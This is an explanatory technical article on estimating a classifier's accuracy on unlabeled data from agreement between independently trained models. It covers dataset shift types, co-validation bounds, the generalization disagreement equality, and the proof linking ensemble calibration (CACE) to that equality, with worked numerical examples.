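# Predicting a model's accuracy on unlabeled data from agreement between models

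## Accuracy, agreement and distribution shift

Agreement-based accuracy estimation is a set of machine learning methods for predicting how often a classifier is right on unlabeled data. A classifier is a program that sorts each input into one of a fixed list of classes, such as "fraud" or "legitimate" for a payment. Measuring its accuracy normally requires inputs whose correct answers, called labels, are already known. Agreement-based methods instead count how often the classifier and a second one give the same answer, which requires no labels, and infer from that count how often each is right.

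Two classifiers can agree and both be wrong, so agreement does not necessarily indicate accuracy. Interest in using it to predict accuracy comes from two regularities in neural networks. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that two separately trained copies of the same network disagree with each other about as often as each is wrong. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that agreement before and after a change in the data often follows nearly the same straight line as accuracy does. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) warns that these straight lines do not hold under every kind of change. Both regularities give estimates for a whole dataset, such as "about 83% of these answers are right", but do not identify which answers are right.

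### The missing labels

Labels for a deployed classifier often arrive late or never. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation or a chargeback, and that a loan takes months to default. Engineers monitor the inputs for drift instead, but drift correlates only weakly with loss of performance. A small change in the inputs may do much more harm than a large one, which may do none.

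In the usual formal setting, someone trains a classifier on data from one source, called in-distribution (ID) data, and holds out some labeled examples from that source. The classifier is then applied to out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which come from a changed source and have plentiful inputs but no labels. The user wants to know the OOD accuracy, but only the ID accuracy is easy to measure.

In-distribution (ID) accuracy alone can be a very poor guide to out-of-distribution accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many models to recognize tumor tissue in slides from several hospitals, then tested them on slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, chance level for a yes-or-no task, to 95%.

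A model's accuracy is the share of inputs on which its answer matches the label. The agreement of two models is the share of inputs on which their answers match each other, and their disagreement rate is one minus that share. If a model matches the label on 870 of 1,000 inputs, its accuracy is 0.87. If it matches a second model on 900 of them, their agreement is 0.90 and their disagreement rate is 0.10. Agreement doesn't depend on the labels, so anyone with the two models can compute it on unlabeled OOD inputs.

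### How the data can change

"Out-of-distribution" covers several different situations. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) complained that researchers used many names for the same concept and reused names for different concepts, and they proposed definitions that separate the cases. Here, *x* denotes an input and *y* its correct label.

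- **Covariate shift**: the mix of inputs changes, but the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same. A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs meets cartoons of cats and dogs.
- **Label shift** (their term is prior probability shift): the classes become more or less common, but each class looks as it did before. A disease spreads, while its symptoms stay the same.
- **Concept shift**: the rule itself changes. Doctors revise the criteria for a diagnosis, and the same patient now gets a different one.

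The cartoon and disease examples come from *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of an online textbook, which also describes an extreme case where the inputs stay the same but every "cat" is redefined as a "dog" and vice versa. A classifier with 90% accuracy drops to 10%, but its agreement with any other classifier does not change, because agreement depends only on the inputs and the models. Agreement-based methods therefore cannot detect a pure concept shift, and neither can any other method that uses only unlabeled inputs, so all of them need some assumption about the shift.

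Performance estimates can be much less accurate when that assumption is wrong. Leest and colleagues tested importance weighting, a standard label-free method, on a model that predicts which subscribers to a music service will leave. The method gives more weight to labeled ID examples that resemble the new inputs, so it assumes covariate shift. In one test, subscribers really did become less active, and the method's estimate of the F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) was off by 0.01. In another, a simulated database fault replaced the activity figures with zeros for half of the subscribers. Recorded activity fell here too, but a zero no longer meant an inactive customer. The estimate was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 when simply assuming that nothing had changed.

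### Ensembles, calibration and the probit scale

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task, and its confidence in a class is the share of members that predict it. If seven of ten networks label an image "cat", two "dog" and one "toad", the ensemble's confidences are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Jiang and colleagues use "ensemble" in this sense, which keeps the minority answers that the common practice of majority voting discards.

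A forecaster is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. In the standard example, which *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) also uses, it should rain on about 70% of the days with a forecast 70% chance of rain. The ensemble above is calibrated if, among all the images that 70% of its members label "cat", 70% show cats. Calibration is different from accuracy. If a collection of ten pictures has seven cats, two dogs and a toad, a model that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 is perfectly calibrated in its top answer, even though it cannot tell the animals apart.

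The probit transform takes a number between 0 and 1 and returns the point on the standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 0.50 becomes 0, 0.90 becomes about 1.28 and 0.99 becomes about 2.33. This stretches differences near the top of the scale. Going from 94% to 99% covers roughly six times the distance of going from 50% to 55%. Miller and colleagues plotted accuracies this way because a quantity confined between 0 and 1 can follow a straight line only over a limited range, while the transformed scale is unbounded. They also found that the trends were substantially straighter on the transformed scale. Baek and colleagues then applied the same transform to agreement.

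### What agreement alone can reveal

Suppose two models are each wrong on a share *e* of the inputs. Let *w* be the share on which both are wrong, and *s* the share on which both give the same wrong answer. There are only two ways for the models to disagree. Either exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on *e* − *w* of the inputs for the first model and *e* − *w* for the second, or both are wrong with different wrong answers, which happens on *w* − *s*. Adding these up:

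disagreement = 2(*e* − *w*) + (*w* − *s*) = 2*e* − *w* − *s*

Since *s* cannot exceed *w*, and *w* cannot exceed *e*, the result can lie anywhere from 0 to 2*e* if *e* is at most one half. For two models that are each wrong on 10% of inputs, that range is 0 to 20%.

| How the errors overlap | *w* | *s* | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical errors | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Partial overlap | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
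| Independent errors, two classes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Disjoint errors | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

In the second row, the disagreement rate equals the error rate exactly. Jiang and colleagues found that real networks come close to this case. It requires *w* + *s* = *e*, but there is no mathematical reason why errors should overlap by exactly that amount.

A user knows the disagreement rate between two models but not their error rates. A disagreement rate of 0.10 is consistent with two models that are each wrong on 5% of inputs and never on the same ones. It is also consistent with two models that are each wrong on 40% of inputs and give the same wrong answer on 35%. Wherever two models disagree, at least one is wrong, so their average error is at least half the disagreement rate. This rate gives no upper bound on the error, because two models could be wrong on every input and still agree on 90%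 of them. Any prediction of accuracy from agreement therefore relies on an assumption about how errors overlap, whether or not the method states it.

The simplest assumption is that errors are independent, so that one model's mistake on an input makes the other's no more likely. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, worked out how far this goes when there are only two classes. Two wrong answers are then always the same wrong answer, so *s* = *w*, and the agreement of two models with errors *e*₁ and *e*₂ is 1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂ + 2*w*. That is one equation with three unknowns. Adding more models does not close the gap: with *N* models there are always *N* fewer equations than unknowns. Independence closes it, because *w* is then just *e*₁ times *e*₂. Three models give three pairwise agreements and three unknown errors, and the system has an exact solution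 if each model does better than chance:

1 − 2*e*₁ = √[(2*a*₁₂ − 1)(2*a*₁₃ − 1) / (2*a*₂₃ − 1)]

where *a*₁₂ is the agreement of models 1 and 2, and so on. If all three pairs agree on 82% of inputs, the formula returns an error of 0.10 for each model, which is correct for independent errors.

The formula quickly becomes inaccurate when models make the same mistakes. If the three error rates stay at 0.10 but each pair of models shares half of its mistakes (*w* = 0.05), agreement rises to 0.90 and the formula gives an error of about 0.053, roughly half the true rate. Platanios and colleagues accepted that competing models rarely make independent errors. Their more general method finds the solution that fits the observed agreements while keeping errors as close to independent as possible. On two real datasets, its estimates were within a few percentage points of the true accuracy.

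One measure of how strongly the errors of real models overlap is the ratio *s*/*w*, the chance that two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) calls it the "same-wrong rate". Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured it on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. For 71 language models on one public leaderboard, the average over pairs was 0.60, where random choice among the wrong options would give 0.33. For 349 models on another, it was 0.42, against 0.13 by chance. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, were both wrong on about 22% of all the questions and gave the same answer on 99.87% of those, so almost none of their shared error shows up as disagreement. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so the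 overlap does not shrink as models improve.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives a more recent example. On its benchmark, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

### Co-validation

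The idea of estimating error from disagreement predates the current interest in neural networks. Platanios and colleagues trace it to a 2001 paper by Dasgupta and others, which used agreement rates to bound the error rates of models with independent errors. In *Co-Validation*, Madani, Pennock and Flake (2004) derived a bound from a much weaker assumption. They trained two models on a two-class task, using the same algorithm but independently drawn training sets.

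Some inputs are harder than others, so the two models' errors do cluster. But fix a single input *x*, and let *e*ₓ be the probability that a model trained on a random training set gets it wrong. Because the two training sets are independent, so are the two models' errors *on that input*. They disagree there with probability 2*e*ₓ(1 − *e*ₓ). Averaging over all inputs gives

*d* = 2(*e* − the average of *e*ₓ²)

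where *d* is the expected disagreement rate and *e* the expected error. This is the overlap identity again, with the average of *e*ₓ² in the place of *w*. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so *d*/2 is at most *e* − *e*², and solving for *e* gives

(1 − √(1 − 2*d*))/2 ≤ *e* ≤ (1 + √(1 − 2*d*))/2

For a disagreement of 0.10, the error lies between 0.053 and 0.947. The upper limit is nearly useless, as Madani and colleagues acknowledged, because a user usually already knows that the error is below one half. The lower limit is tight only if every input is equally hard. This is the case of fully independent errors, which is why the three-model formula above also gave 0.053.

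They acknowledged that the bound can mislead. An algorithm that always outputs the same class never disagrees with itself, however inaccurate it is. As a partial safeguard, they took the larger of the disagreement bound and the error on the training data, but this also fails if an algorithm memorizes its training examples and outputs the same class for everything else. The algorithms they tried did not behave this way, and the bound did not tend to be very far below the true error.

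Madani and colleagues split a labeled training set in half, trained a support vector machine (a classical type of classifier) on each half, and counted how often the two disagreed on unlabeled data. The tasks included telling baseball posts from hockey posts in online newsgroups. With randomly chosen training examples, disagreement underestimated the error, and ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the labeled data and tests on the rest, was more accurate. Disagreement was more accurate under active learning, where the algorithm chooses which examples a person should label. The algorithm tends to choose hard examples, so the labeled data no longer resemble the data the model will face, and cross-validation overestimated the error. Disagreement avoided this problem because it was measured on the ordinary unlabeled inputs. It was also better for choosing among models.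 In 26 comparisons, it beat two-fold cross-validation 16 times, lost 5 times and tied 5 times, and it beat leave-one-out cross-validation 18 times and lost 6 times.

This is an early case of agreement helping because the labeled and unlabeled data differ. However, each of the two models learned from only half of the labels, so the bound applied to weaker models than the one a user would want to deploy.

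## Two training runs disagree about as often as each is wrong

Co-validation could use the disagreement between two models only to set a lower limit on their error. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) reported that, for many kinds of classifier, two models with separate training sets disagree nearly as often as each is wrong. They called this the agreement property. Jiang and colleagues extended it to models with the same training set and renamed it the generalization disagreement equality (GDE). It holds if the expected disagreement rate of two independent training runs equals their expected test error, the share of new inputs that they get wrong.

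### Separate training sets

Nakkiran and Bansal drew two non-overlapping training sets from the same source, trained one classifier on each in the same way, and compared their answers on test inputs. Most of their experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, or CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. On both, they trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, with up to 25,000 images per training set. They also tried kernel methods, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples, and decision trees on 92 small tabular tasks. In all these experiments, the two classifiers disagreed about as often as each was wrong, even when their error was high, though some of the kernel results deviated slightly.

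In practice, two networks that are each right on half of the images in a ten-class task agree with each other on about half of the images. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes, they would agree on only about 28%. If they made mostly the same errors, they would agree on far more than half.

The paper presents the equality as one case of a broader pattern. When a classifier fits its training data perfectly, its answers on new inputs tend to have the same statistics as the training labels, including the mistakes in them. In one experiment, Nakkiran and Bansal trained a network to separate animals from objects after relabeling 30% of the training cats as objects. On new images, the network called roughly 30% of cats objects but rarely did so for other animals. The agreement property follows if a second network's answers are statistically interchangeable with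 the labels, because the first network should then match those answers about as often as it matches the labels.

Nakkiran and Bansal relabeled 40% of the zeros in a set of handwritten digits as ones, then trained 100 kernel classifiers on different noisy samples. For a new zero, about 60% of the classifiers should output "zero" and 40% "one", and the observed shares were close to this. Two such classifiers agree on a zero with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A test label with the same noise is also "zero" 60% of the time, so a classifier matches it with the same probability.

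Better classifiers would disagree less often than they are wrong here. If two models ignored the noise and answered "zero" for every zero, they would never disagree on those images, but their answers would not match 40% of the noisy labels. Majority voting has roughly this effect. Nakkiran and Bansal found that random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, do not reproduce label noise the way single trees do.

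The agreement property was proved for one very simple method, the nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example. Its accuracy is the chance that an input and its nearest training example have the same label. The agreement of two such classifiers is the chance that the input's two nearest examples, one from each training set, have the same label. If both kinds of pairs have nearly the same distribution, accuracy and agreement are nearly equal. There was no comparable proof for neural networks.

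### Easy and hard inputs

One possible explanation is that every input is either easy or hard. All networks get the easy inputs right, and on a hard input each network picks a class at random. With ten classes, a network gets a hard input wrong 90% of the time, and two networks also disagree on it 90% of the time. If 20% of the inputs are hard, error and disagreement are both 18%.

To test this, Nakkiran and Bansal trained 100 ResNet18 networks on random subsets of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and recorded the share of networks that classified each test image correctly. If the explanation were correct, these shares would cluster at 100% and 10%. They did not, and Jiang and colleagues later saw no such clusters in their own experiments.

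A weaker explanation doesn't require random guessing, only that the chance of an error equals the chance of a disagreement on each input. Nakkiran and Bansal checked this with 5,000 pairs of kernel classifiers, each trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy and agreement differed by only 0.008 over the whole test set, but by 0.133 on average on individual images. Agreement was higher than accuracy on some images and lower on others.

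Suppose 90% of training runs give one answer for an image and 10% give another. Two runs disagree about the image with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The chance that a run is wrong is 0.10 if the majority answer is right and 0.90 if the majority answer is wrong. Disagreement is therefore higher than the error rate on images the majority gets right and far lower on images it gets wrong, and the two rates are equal over the whole dataset only if these differences cancel. Nakkiran and Bansal left the cause of this cancellation as an open problem, and Jiang and colleagues traced it to the calibration of the ensemble of training runs.

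### The same training set

Like co-validation, the agreement property limited each model to learning from at most half of the labels. Jiang and colleagues asked what happens if both networks learn from the same examples.

Two such networks can still differ because training involves randomness. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, starts from random weights and adjusts them after each small batch of examples, drawn in random order. Jiang and colleagues compared pairs of networks that differed only in their initial weights, only in the order of the data, only in the data itself, or in both the data and the initial weights. Most of the networks were variants of ResNet18 with different widths, learning rates and other training settings, all trained until they fit the training data perfectly or nearly so. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house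 numbers.

One would expect two networks trained on the same data to make mostly the same mistakes, and so to disagree much less often than each is wrong. For each source of randomness, the table gives averages over 100 ResNet18 networks, each trained on 10,000 examples.

| What differs between runs | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 disagreement | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
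| Data and initialization | 0.336 | 0.348 | 0.679 | 0.695 |
| Data only | 0.341 | 0.354 | 0.682 | 0.698 |
| Initialization only | 0.337 | 0.307 | 0.681 | 0.595 |
| Order only | 0.335 | 0.302 | 0.679 | 0.588 |

On CIFAR-10, sharing the training data lowers the disagreement by only about 0.05. By the overlap identity, disagreement can equal error only if *w* + *s* = *e*. For networks that differ only in initialization, *w* + *s* is 0.367 and *e* is 0.337, so their errors overlap slightly too much. For networks that also differ in their data, *w* + *s* is 0.324 and *e* is 0.336, so their errors overlap slightly too little.

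The match is clearly worse on CIFAR-100. Two networks with different initializations give an estimated accuracy of about 41%, while the true accuracy is 32%. Rates described as "approximately equal" can therefore differ by nine percentage points, and the accuracy estimate is always too high when the networks share their data.

The same pattern appeared across the network variants. The error was typically 0.9 to 1 times the disagreement rate when the two runs used different training data, and 1 to 1.3 times when they shared it. The error stayed about as close to the disagreement rate on CIFAR-100, and also on CIFAR-10 with only 2,000 training examples, where networks got as many as 50% to 60% of the test images wrong.

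A biased estimate can still help in choosing between networks if it puts them in the right order. Jiang and colleagues measured how well disagreement does this with Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of variants. Tau is 1 if the variant with more disagreement always has the higher error, and 0 if this happens half the time. On CIFAR-10, tau was 0.95 for different data, 0.90 for different data and initialization, 0.86 for different initialization and 0.81 for different order. A tau of 0.81 means that disagreement orders about nine out of ten pairs correctly.

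These figures are somewhat inflated because they mix variants trained with and without data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images). Among the augmented variants alone, tau fell to 0.65 for different initialization and 0.63 for different order, which means about four out of five pairs were ranked correctly. This is still a good result, since these variants differed only mildly in error.

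The disagreement rate of a single pair of networks is also noisier than the averages in the table. Among ResNet18 variants with different initializations and no augmentation, one pair's disagreement rate differed from the error rate by an average of 11.2% of the mean of the two rates. Averaging over four pairs reduced this gap to 3.4%. The extra pairs barely improved the ranking of the variants, so they are mainly worth training when the exact error matters.

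### Why the source of randomness matters so little

Surprisingly, training on the same examples in a new order has almost the same effect as training on new examples. Jiang and colleagues considered a natural explanation, that the first steps of training largely determine the final network. If so, order and data should have similar effects, because two runs with different orders use different examples in those first steps, as if they had separate training sets.

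But this can't explain why networks that differ only in initialization disagree about as much as networks trained with different data orders, since they see the same examples in the same order. Jiang and colleagues thought a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li was more promising, though they did not test it. According to this theory, the random starting weights lead networks to rely on different features of the same images. One network might recognize a car by its wheels and another by its windows, so the two would fail on different photographs.

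The equality also held for convolutional networks simpler than ResNets on CIFAR-10. Fully connected networks, which have no built-in structure for images, deviated more from it when trained on all of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The equality held when they were trained on only 2,000 examples.

### Photographs, art, cartoons and sketches

All of these tests used new data from the same source as the training data. Nakkiran and Bansal warned that the agreement property degrades on data from other sources, making it less helpful for estimating error there. Jiang and colleagues tested it on PACS, a dataset with the same seven classes in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They trained pairs of ResNet50 networks, a deeper version of ResNet18, on one style and tested them on all four. Some pairs started from random weights. Others started from a network pre-trained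 on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, so the two networks in each pair initially differed only in the weights of their final layers.

The table shows the results for pre-trained networks, ordered by the gap between error and disagreement.

| Trained on | Tested on | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon | Art | 0.256 | 0.253 |
| Cartoon | Photo | 0.136 | 0.133 |
| Art | Photo | 0.051 | 0.059 |
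| Art | Sketch | 0.387 | 0.364 |
| Cartoon | Sketch | 0.267 | 0.240 |
| Sketch | Cartoon | 0.306 | 0.256 |
| Photo | Art | 0.332 | 0.265 |
| Art | Cartoon | 0.323 | 0.252 |
| Sketch | Art | 0.519 | 0.414 |
| Sketch | Photo | 0.520 | 0.291 |
| Photo | Cartoon | 0.672 | 0.210 |
| Photo | Sketch | 0.718 | 0.250 |

Jiang and colleagues counted the last three transfers as failures and the other nine as approximately satisfying the equality. The count of nine is generous, because although the gap is below 0.03 in five of them, it is about 0.10 from sketches to art. Disagreement was lower than the error in 11 of the 12 transfers, so using it to estimate accuracy under these shifts nearly always gave too high a figure.

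The failures are worse than the size of the gaps suggests, because the disagreement rate gives no sign of them. Two networks trained on photographs disagreed on 21% of the cartoons but were wrong on 67%, while two trained on cartoons disagreed on 25% of the art and were wrong on 26%. Someone without labels would wrongly conclude that the first pair was more accurate.

Pre-training often brought the disagreement rate closer to the error rate. This surprised Jiang and colleagues, because networks that start with the same learned features might be expected to make the same mistakes and rarely disagree. When trained on cartoons and tested on art, pre-trained networks had almost identical error and disagreement rates, while networks trained from scratch had an error rate of 0.69 and a disagreement rate of only 0.42.

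### Where the equality stands

The evidence for the GDE is still strongest for image classifiers that fit their training data perfectly and are tested on new data from the same source, which is roughly the setting where Nakkiran and Bansal found it. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, reproduced the close link between error and disagreement with 25 wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. They started with the images the networks agreed on most and gradually added more disputed ones. The error rose almost linearly with the disagreement rate, apart from an offset. Kirsch and Gal objected only to the calibration explanation for this regularity.

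The condition that models fit their training data perfectly seems to matter. *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training* (2023) describes the equality as a finding about models with zero training error. Theisen (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, gives a reason to doubt that it extends much further. Theisen proved that combining models improves accuracy a lot when their disagreement is large relative to their error, and only a little when it is small. In the experiments, combining improved accuracy considerably more for tree-based models that do not fit their training data perfectly than for models that do. This suggests that the ratio of disagreement to error varies between kinds of model, whereas the GDE requires it to be one.

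More recent papers tend to build on the equality. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) cites it and uses the disagreement rate to measure how much a tiny change to a network during training alters its later answers. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) accepts it as an observed fact but points out that the work behind it does not establish when independently trained models will agree.

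Outside classification, disagreement needs a different definition because two numerical predictions are almost never identical. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) studied an ensemble that predicts a robot's motion, with disagreement defined as the spread of the predictions. Differences in difficulty between trajectories accounted for about half of the joint variation of disagreement and error. But disagreement still tracked error within a single trajectory, at a fixed number of steps ahead. The spread ranked the errors well but had the wrong scale, so unlike the disagreement rate of two classifiers, it could not be used directly as an estimate of the error.

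## Why a calibrated ensemble makes disagreement equal error

If 90% of training runs give an image one label and 10% give it another, two runs disagree about it with probability 0.18. Suppose the majority is right on 90% of all the images with this split. A run's average chance of error on them is then 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.18, the same as the disagreement rate. An ensemble is calibrated when its majorities are right at a rate equal to their share of the runs, and the differences between error and disagreement on individual images then cancel. Jiang and colleagues proved that this holds in general.

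### Class-wise and class-aggregated calibration

The ensemble in the theorem consists of all the networks that a training procedure could produce, not just the few already trained. Its confidence in class *k* for an input *x*, written *h*ₖ(*x*), is the probability that a network from a random training run predicts *k* for *x*.

Most papers measure calibration only for a model's top answer. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), is the average gap between the confidence in the top answer and how often that answer is right. But runs disagree when some give minority answers, so the theorem needs a condition that covers those answers too.

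Class-wise calibration is such a condition. It holds if, for every class *k* and every confidence *q*,

P(label is *k*, given that *h*ₖ(*x*) = *q*) = *q*

For example, among the images that only 10% of networks call a toad, 10% must be toads.

Class-aggregated calibration requires this only after pooling the classes. Take every pair of an input and a class in which the class has confidence *q*. The class must be the correct label in a share *q* of these pairs:

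Σₖ P(label is *k* and *h*ₖ(*x*) = *q*) / Σₖ P(*h*ₖ(*x*) = *q*) = *q*

Suppose the ensemble has confidence 0.7 in "cat" as often as in "dog", but the true label is "cat" in 60% of the first cases and "dog" in 80% of the second. This violates class-wise calibration, which requires 70% for each class. Class-aggregated calibration requires 70% only when the classes are pooled, so it holds at this confidence level. An input counts twice in the pool if two classes have the same confidence, for example when half of the networks answer "cat" and half answer "dog".

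Real ensembles come closer to meeting the weaker condition than the stronger one. Jiang and colleagues plotted confidence against the share of correct labels for five randomly chosen classes of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The curves for single classes varied considerably, while the pooled curve was much closer to perfect calibration.

### The proof

The theorem is that if the ensemble satisfies either form of calibration on some data, the GDE holds on that data. The theorem applies to any kind of classifier and any source of randomness between runs. The data can come from a different distribution than the training data, as long as the ensemble is calibrated on it.

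With two classes, called 0 and 1, the proof takes four steps.

1. Group the inputs by the ensemble's confidence *q* in class 0. The confidence in class 1 is then 1 − *q* throughout the group.
2. Draw two runs at random. On any input in the group, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1 with probability *q*(1 − *q*), and the reverse happens with the same probability. The expected disagreement is therefore 2*q*(1 − *q*).
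3. Draw one run and compare it with the labels. Because of calibration, a share *q* of the group belongs to class 0, and the run is wrong on these inputs with probability 1 − *q*. The remaining 1 − *q* belong to class 1, and the run is wrong on them with probability *q*. The expected error is *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q*, which is again 2*q*(1 − *q*).
4. The two quantities are equal in every group, so they are equal over the whole dataset.

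Only step 3 uses calibration. In a calibrated group, the labels have the same mix of classes as the answers of random runs, so a run disagrees with the labels as often, on average, as it disagrees with another run. This argument requires error and disagreement to match only within each group, whereas the easy-and-hard explanation that Nakkiran and Bansal ruled out required them to match on every input.

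With more classes, two runs disagree on an input with probability Σₖ *q*ₖ(1 − *q*ₖ), because the first run outputs class *k* with probability *q*ₖ and the second outputs a different class with probability 1 − *q*ₖ. For confidences of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, this is 0.21 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.46. If the labels of inputs with these confidences follow the same proportions, the label is class *k* with probability *q*ₖ and a run misses it with probability 1 − *q*ₖ, so the expected error is the same sum. The full proof takes these sums over the pooled pairs of inputs and classes, so class-aggregated calibration is enough.

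The theorem equates pairwise disagreement with the average error of single runs, which is 46% in the three-class example. A majority vote over all runs would be wrong on only 30% of the inputs, so pairwise disagreement would overestimate the vote's error.

Calibration is sufficient for the equality but not necessary, so finding that disagreement equals error does not prove that the ensemble is calibrated. Jiang and colleagues showed this with a small example. The ensemble's confidence in class 0 is 0.1 on half of the inputs and 0.2 on the other half, so the disagreement is 0.18 on the first half and 0.32 on the second, or 0.25 overall. Class 0 is the correct label for 25% of the first half and none of the second. The ensemble is therefore badly calibrated on both halves, but its error is 0.30 on the first and 0.20 on the second, which also averages 0.25.

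### What miscalibration does to the estimate

Suppose the ensemble has confidence 0.8 in class 0 on every input. Disagreement is then 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If class 0 is correct 80% of the time, the error is also 0.32. If it is correct only 60% of the time, the error rises to 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44, but disagreement stays at 0.32, so someone without labels would not see the change.

| How often class 0 is correct | Disagreement | Error | Error minus disagreement | CACE |
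|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.32 | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 30% | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The last column is the class-aggregated calibration error (CACE), which Jiang and colleagues introduced to measure how far an ensemble is from class-aggregated calibration. Each confidence *q* contributes the absolute difference between *q* and the share of pairs with that confidence in which the class is correct, multiplied by the average number of such pairs per input. CACE is the sum of these contributions. In the 60% row, class 0 has confidence 0.8 and is correct 60% of the time, while class 1 has confidence 0.2 and is correct 40% of the time. Both differences are 0.2, and each confidence occurs once per input, so CACE is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.40.

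Jiang and colleagues proved that the gap between expected disagreement and expected error is never larger than CACE. In the 60% row the gap is 0.12, so the bound holds but is more than three times too large. The exact gap comes from a similar sum, with two changes: each difference keeps its sign, and it has a weight of 1 − *q*. For the 60% row this gives

(0.6 − 0.8) × 0.2 + (0.4 − 0.2) × 0.8 = −0.04 + 0.16 = 0.12

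CACE ignores the signs of the errors, so it adds errors that would otherwise cancel, and it replaces every weight with 1. Keeping the weights while still ignoring the signs would lower the bound to 0.20 here. Jiang and colleagues considered this refinement, which can tighten the bound by up to a factor of two, but kept the simpler version because it is easier to interpret.

Two ensembles with the same CACE can have very different gaps between error and disagreement. With two classes, if class 0 has confidence *q* and is correct in a share *r* of cases, error minus disagreement is (*q* − *r*)(2*q* − 1). At *q* = 0.5 this is zero for any *r*, because a run that is equally likely to give either answer is wrong half the time whatever the labels are, and two such runs disagree half the time. The same miscalibration produces the largest gap when nearly all runs agree. If the ensemble is overconfident,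 disagreement is too low and the accuracy estimate is too high, as it was in almost all the errors on the PACS transfers.

### Calibration of trained networks

Earlier researchers had found that ensembles of neural networks tend to be well calibrated even though single networks are usually overconfident. However, they generally averaged the networks' class probabilities, and they checked calibration only for the top answer. Jiang and colleagues needed to know whether an ensemble that counts each network's final answer as one vote is calibrated over all classes.

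They estimated CACE for the ResNet18 networks from their CIFAR-10 comparison by sorting the confidences into ten bins. The table gives the gap between error and disagreement, then CACE for ensembles of three sizes.

| What differs between runs | Gap | CACE, 100 networks | CACE, 5 networks | CACE, 2 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and initialization | 0.012 | 0.044 | 0.206 | 0.424 |
| Data only | 0.013 | 0.049 | 0.224 | 0.441 |
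| Initialization only | 0.030 | 0.098 | 0.278 | 0.450 |
| Order only | 0.033 | 0.101 | 0.278 | 0.459 |

For 100 networks, CACE is low and follows the gap closely. Both are roughly twice as large when the networks share their training data. On CIFAR-100, CACE was about 0.13 for networks trained on different data and 0.38 to 0.39 for networks trained on the same data, while the gap grew from about 0.015 to 0.09. This is good evidence that calibration is related to the equality.

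CACE is much weaker as a guarantee. Two CIFAR-10 networks with different initializations disagree on 30.7% of images on average. Knowing that CACE is 0.098 narrows the error only to between 0.21 and 0.40. On CIFAR-100, the range is 0.21 to 0.98, which is almost no information. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that the bound is loose and suggested that the cause might be too few data or models, or a theory that needs refining.

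CACE also varied with the gap between disagreement and error on PACS, though less regularly. For ensembles of ten pre-trained networks, CACE was 1.07 when the networks were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons, and disagreement was 0.46 lower than the error. When they were trained on art and tested on sketches, the gap was only 0.02, but CACE was 0.24, about five times its value for networks trained on photographs and tested on new photographs.

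### Why one pair is enough

An ensemble of two networks has a CACE above 0.4 in every row of the table, yet the disagreement between two networks predicts their error well. Jiang and colleagues found this surprising.

The theorem does not require a small ensemble to be well calibrated. A two-network ensemble can give a class a confidence of only 0, 0.5 or 1. Whenever the two networks agree, the confidence is 1, even though both may be wrong, so the ensemble is almost certain to be overconfident. But the theorem is about the ensemble of all possible training runs. A pair is a random sample from that ensemble, so its disagreement rate is correct on average even if the pair itself is poorly calibrated.

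The average alone does not guarantee that any one pair will be close to it. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the disagreement rate had a standard deviation of only 0.015 to 0.022, about the same as the error rate. Jiang and colleagues offered a preliminary bound on this variation. If the GDE holds, and no two networks disagree more often than κ times the sum of their error rates, then

Var(disagreement) ≤ 2κ² Var(error) + (4κ² − 1) × (expected error)²

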